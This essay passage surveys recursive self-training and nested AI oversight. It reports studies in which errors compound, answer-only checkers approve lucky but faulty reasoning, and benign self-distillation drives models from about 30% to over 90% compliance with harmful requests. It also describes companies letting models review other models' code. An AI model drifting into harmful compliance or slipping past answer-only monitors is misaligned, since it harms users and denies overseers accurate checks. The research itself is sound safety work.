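Yudkowsky also gave the example of a network that plays slightly better Go when it computes for longer. One can train a new network to reach the improved result directly and then repeat the process, but this will work only while extra computation still helps, because nothing outside the network measures whether its play is improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

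Experiments on self-training give mixed evidence about what happens to errors. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) studied models that solve short problems, join the answers into labels for longer problems, and train on those labels. Mistakes in the short answers carry over into the longer ones. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and each round doubles the length of the problems, five rounds without correction would raise the error rate to about 28%. Over twelve rounds of a grid-navigation task, models that started with lower accuracy stopped improving earlier and kept smaller gains.

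The rule for joining answers can also introduce errors, even when every part is correct. When adding long numbers, for example, joining the sums of two blocks of digits gives the wrong total if someone forgets to carry a one between them. Filtering out bad labels restored progress on addition. It didn't help enough on a task about the longest run of repeated symbols, because no correct examples of the longer runs the model still had to learn were left after filtering.

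*Trust Functions* (2026) found that filtering labels could improve a chain of weak supervisors, in which each student became the next teacher. The chain began with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and ended with a 14-billion-parameter one. On strategy games, the three students in an unfiltered chain scored 30.1, 34.2 and 39.1. Training each student only on labels rated as trustworthy by a filter raised the scores to 36.9, 40.1 and 48.2. The final student also did better than one trained in a single step by either the smallest model or the 8-billion-parameter model, and better than one trained on the same budget of true labels. This is good evidence that intermediate steps can help, at least when the goal is skill at a game.

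Final scores can hide errors that build up in a model's reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* calls it "drift" when a model reaches a correct answer by luck and then trains on the faulty reasoning that led to it. An overseer that checks only answers will approve such solutions round after round.

The most worrying result concerns safety rather than accuracy. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that declined or safely answered all 20 harmful requests in the training set. In the main version, a model wrote an answer after seeing a harmless extra phrase, such as "Excellent", and was then trained to write the same answer without the phrase. The updated model became the teacher for the next round. On a separate test, a 14-billion-parameter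 Qwen3 model went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to as many as 97%, and a Phi-4 model of the same size went from 26% to 94%.

The effect was smaller, but still large, when the models trained on-policy. It also appeared when a simulated user praised the model for refusing, but not when the training used the phrase "Do not help with my request". The increase was greater in larger models. Performance on mathematics and following instructions stayed intact, so a developer who tracked only those abilities would have missed the problem.

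Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the phrase slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. In that case there was no ability gap and each round's signal gap was tiny, yet the total change was very large. However, the reported figures come from the point in training where compliance was highest, and the models eventually began to produce nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, although the researchers found some that did. Still, checking that each model's outputs were safe before training on them was not enough to keep its successors safe.

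Monitoring the total change since the start may help, because comparing each model only with the one before it could miss a slow drift. *SAHOO* (2026) reports that models improved themselves by 3.8% to 18.3% on three kinds of task while a measure of drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44 the researchers had set. But the paper compares this with unmonitored training only implicitly, and a score below the limit is reassuring only if the measure captures the changes that matter.

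### What do AI companies do now?

No leading AI company has published evidence that it runs such a chain in production, with each model shown to be trustworthy before it oversees the next. Models already check one another's work, mainly because there is too much for people to read. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

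An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one produced, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. The reviewer is then only as capable as the model it reviews, and probably shares many of its blind spots. Nested oversight also differs because the overseer has earned trust before it judges anything.

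In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human reviewers have left fewer comments per line. The same paper argues that volume alone may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Some recent proposals would slow the chain, for example with checkpoints as capabilities rise or a compulsory delay before a new model may help with AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.
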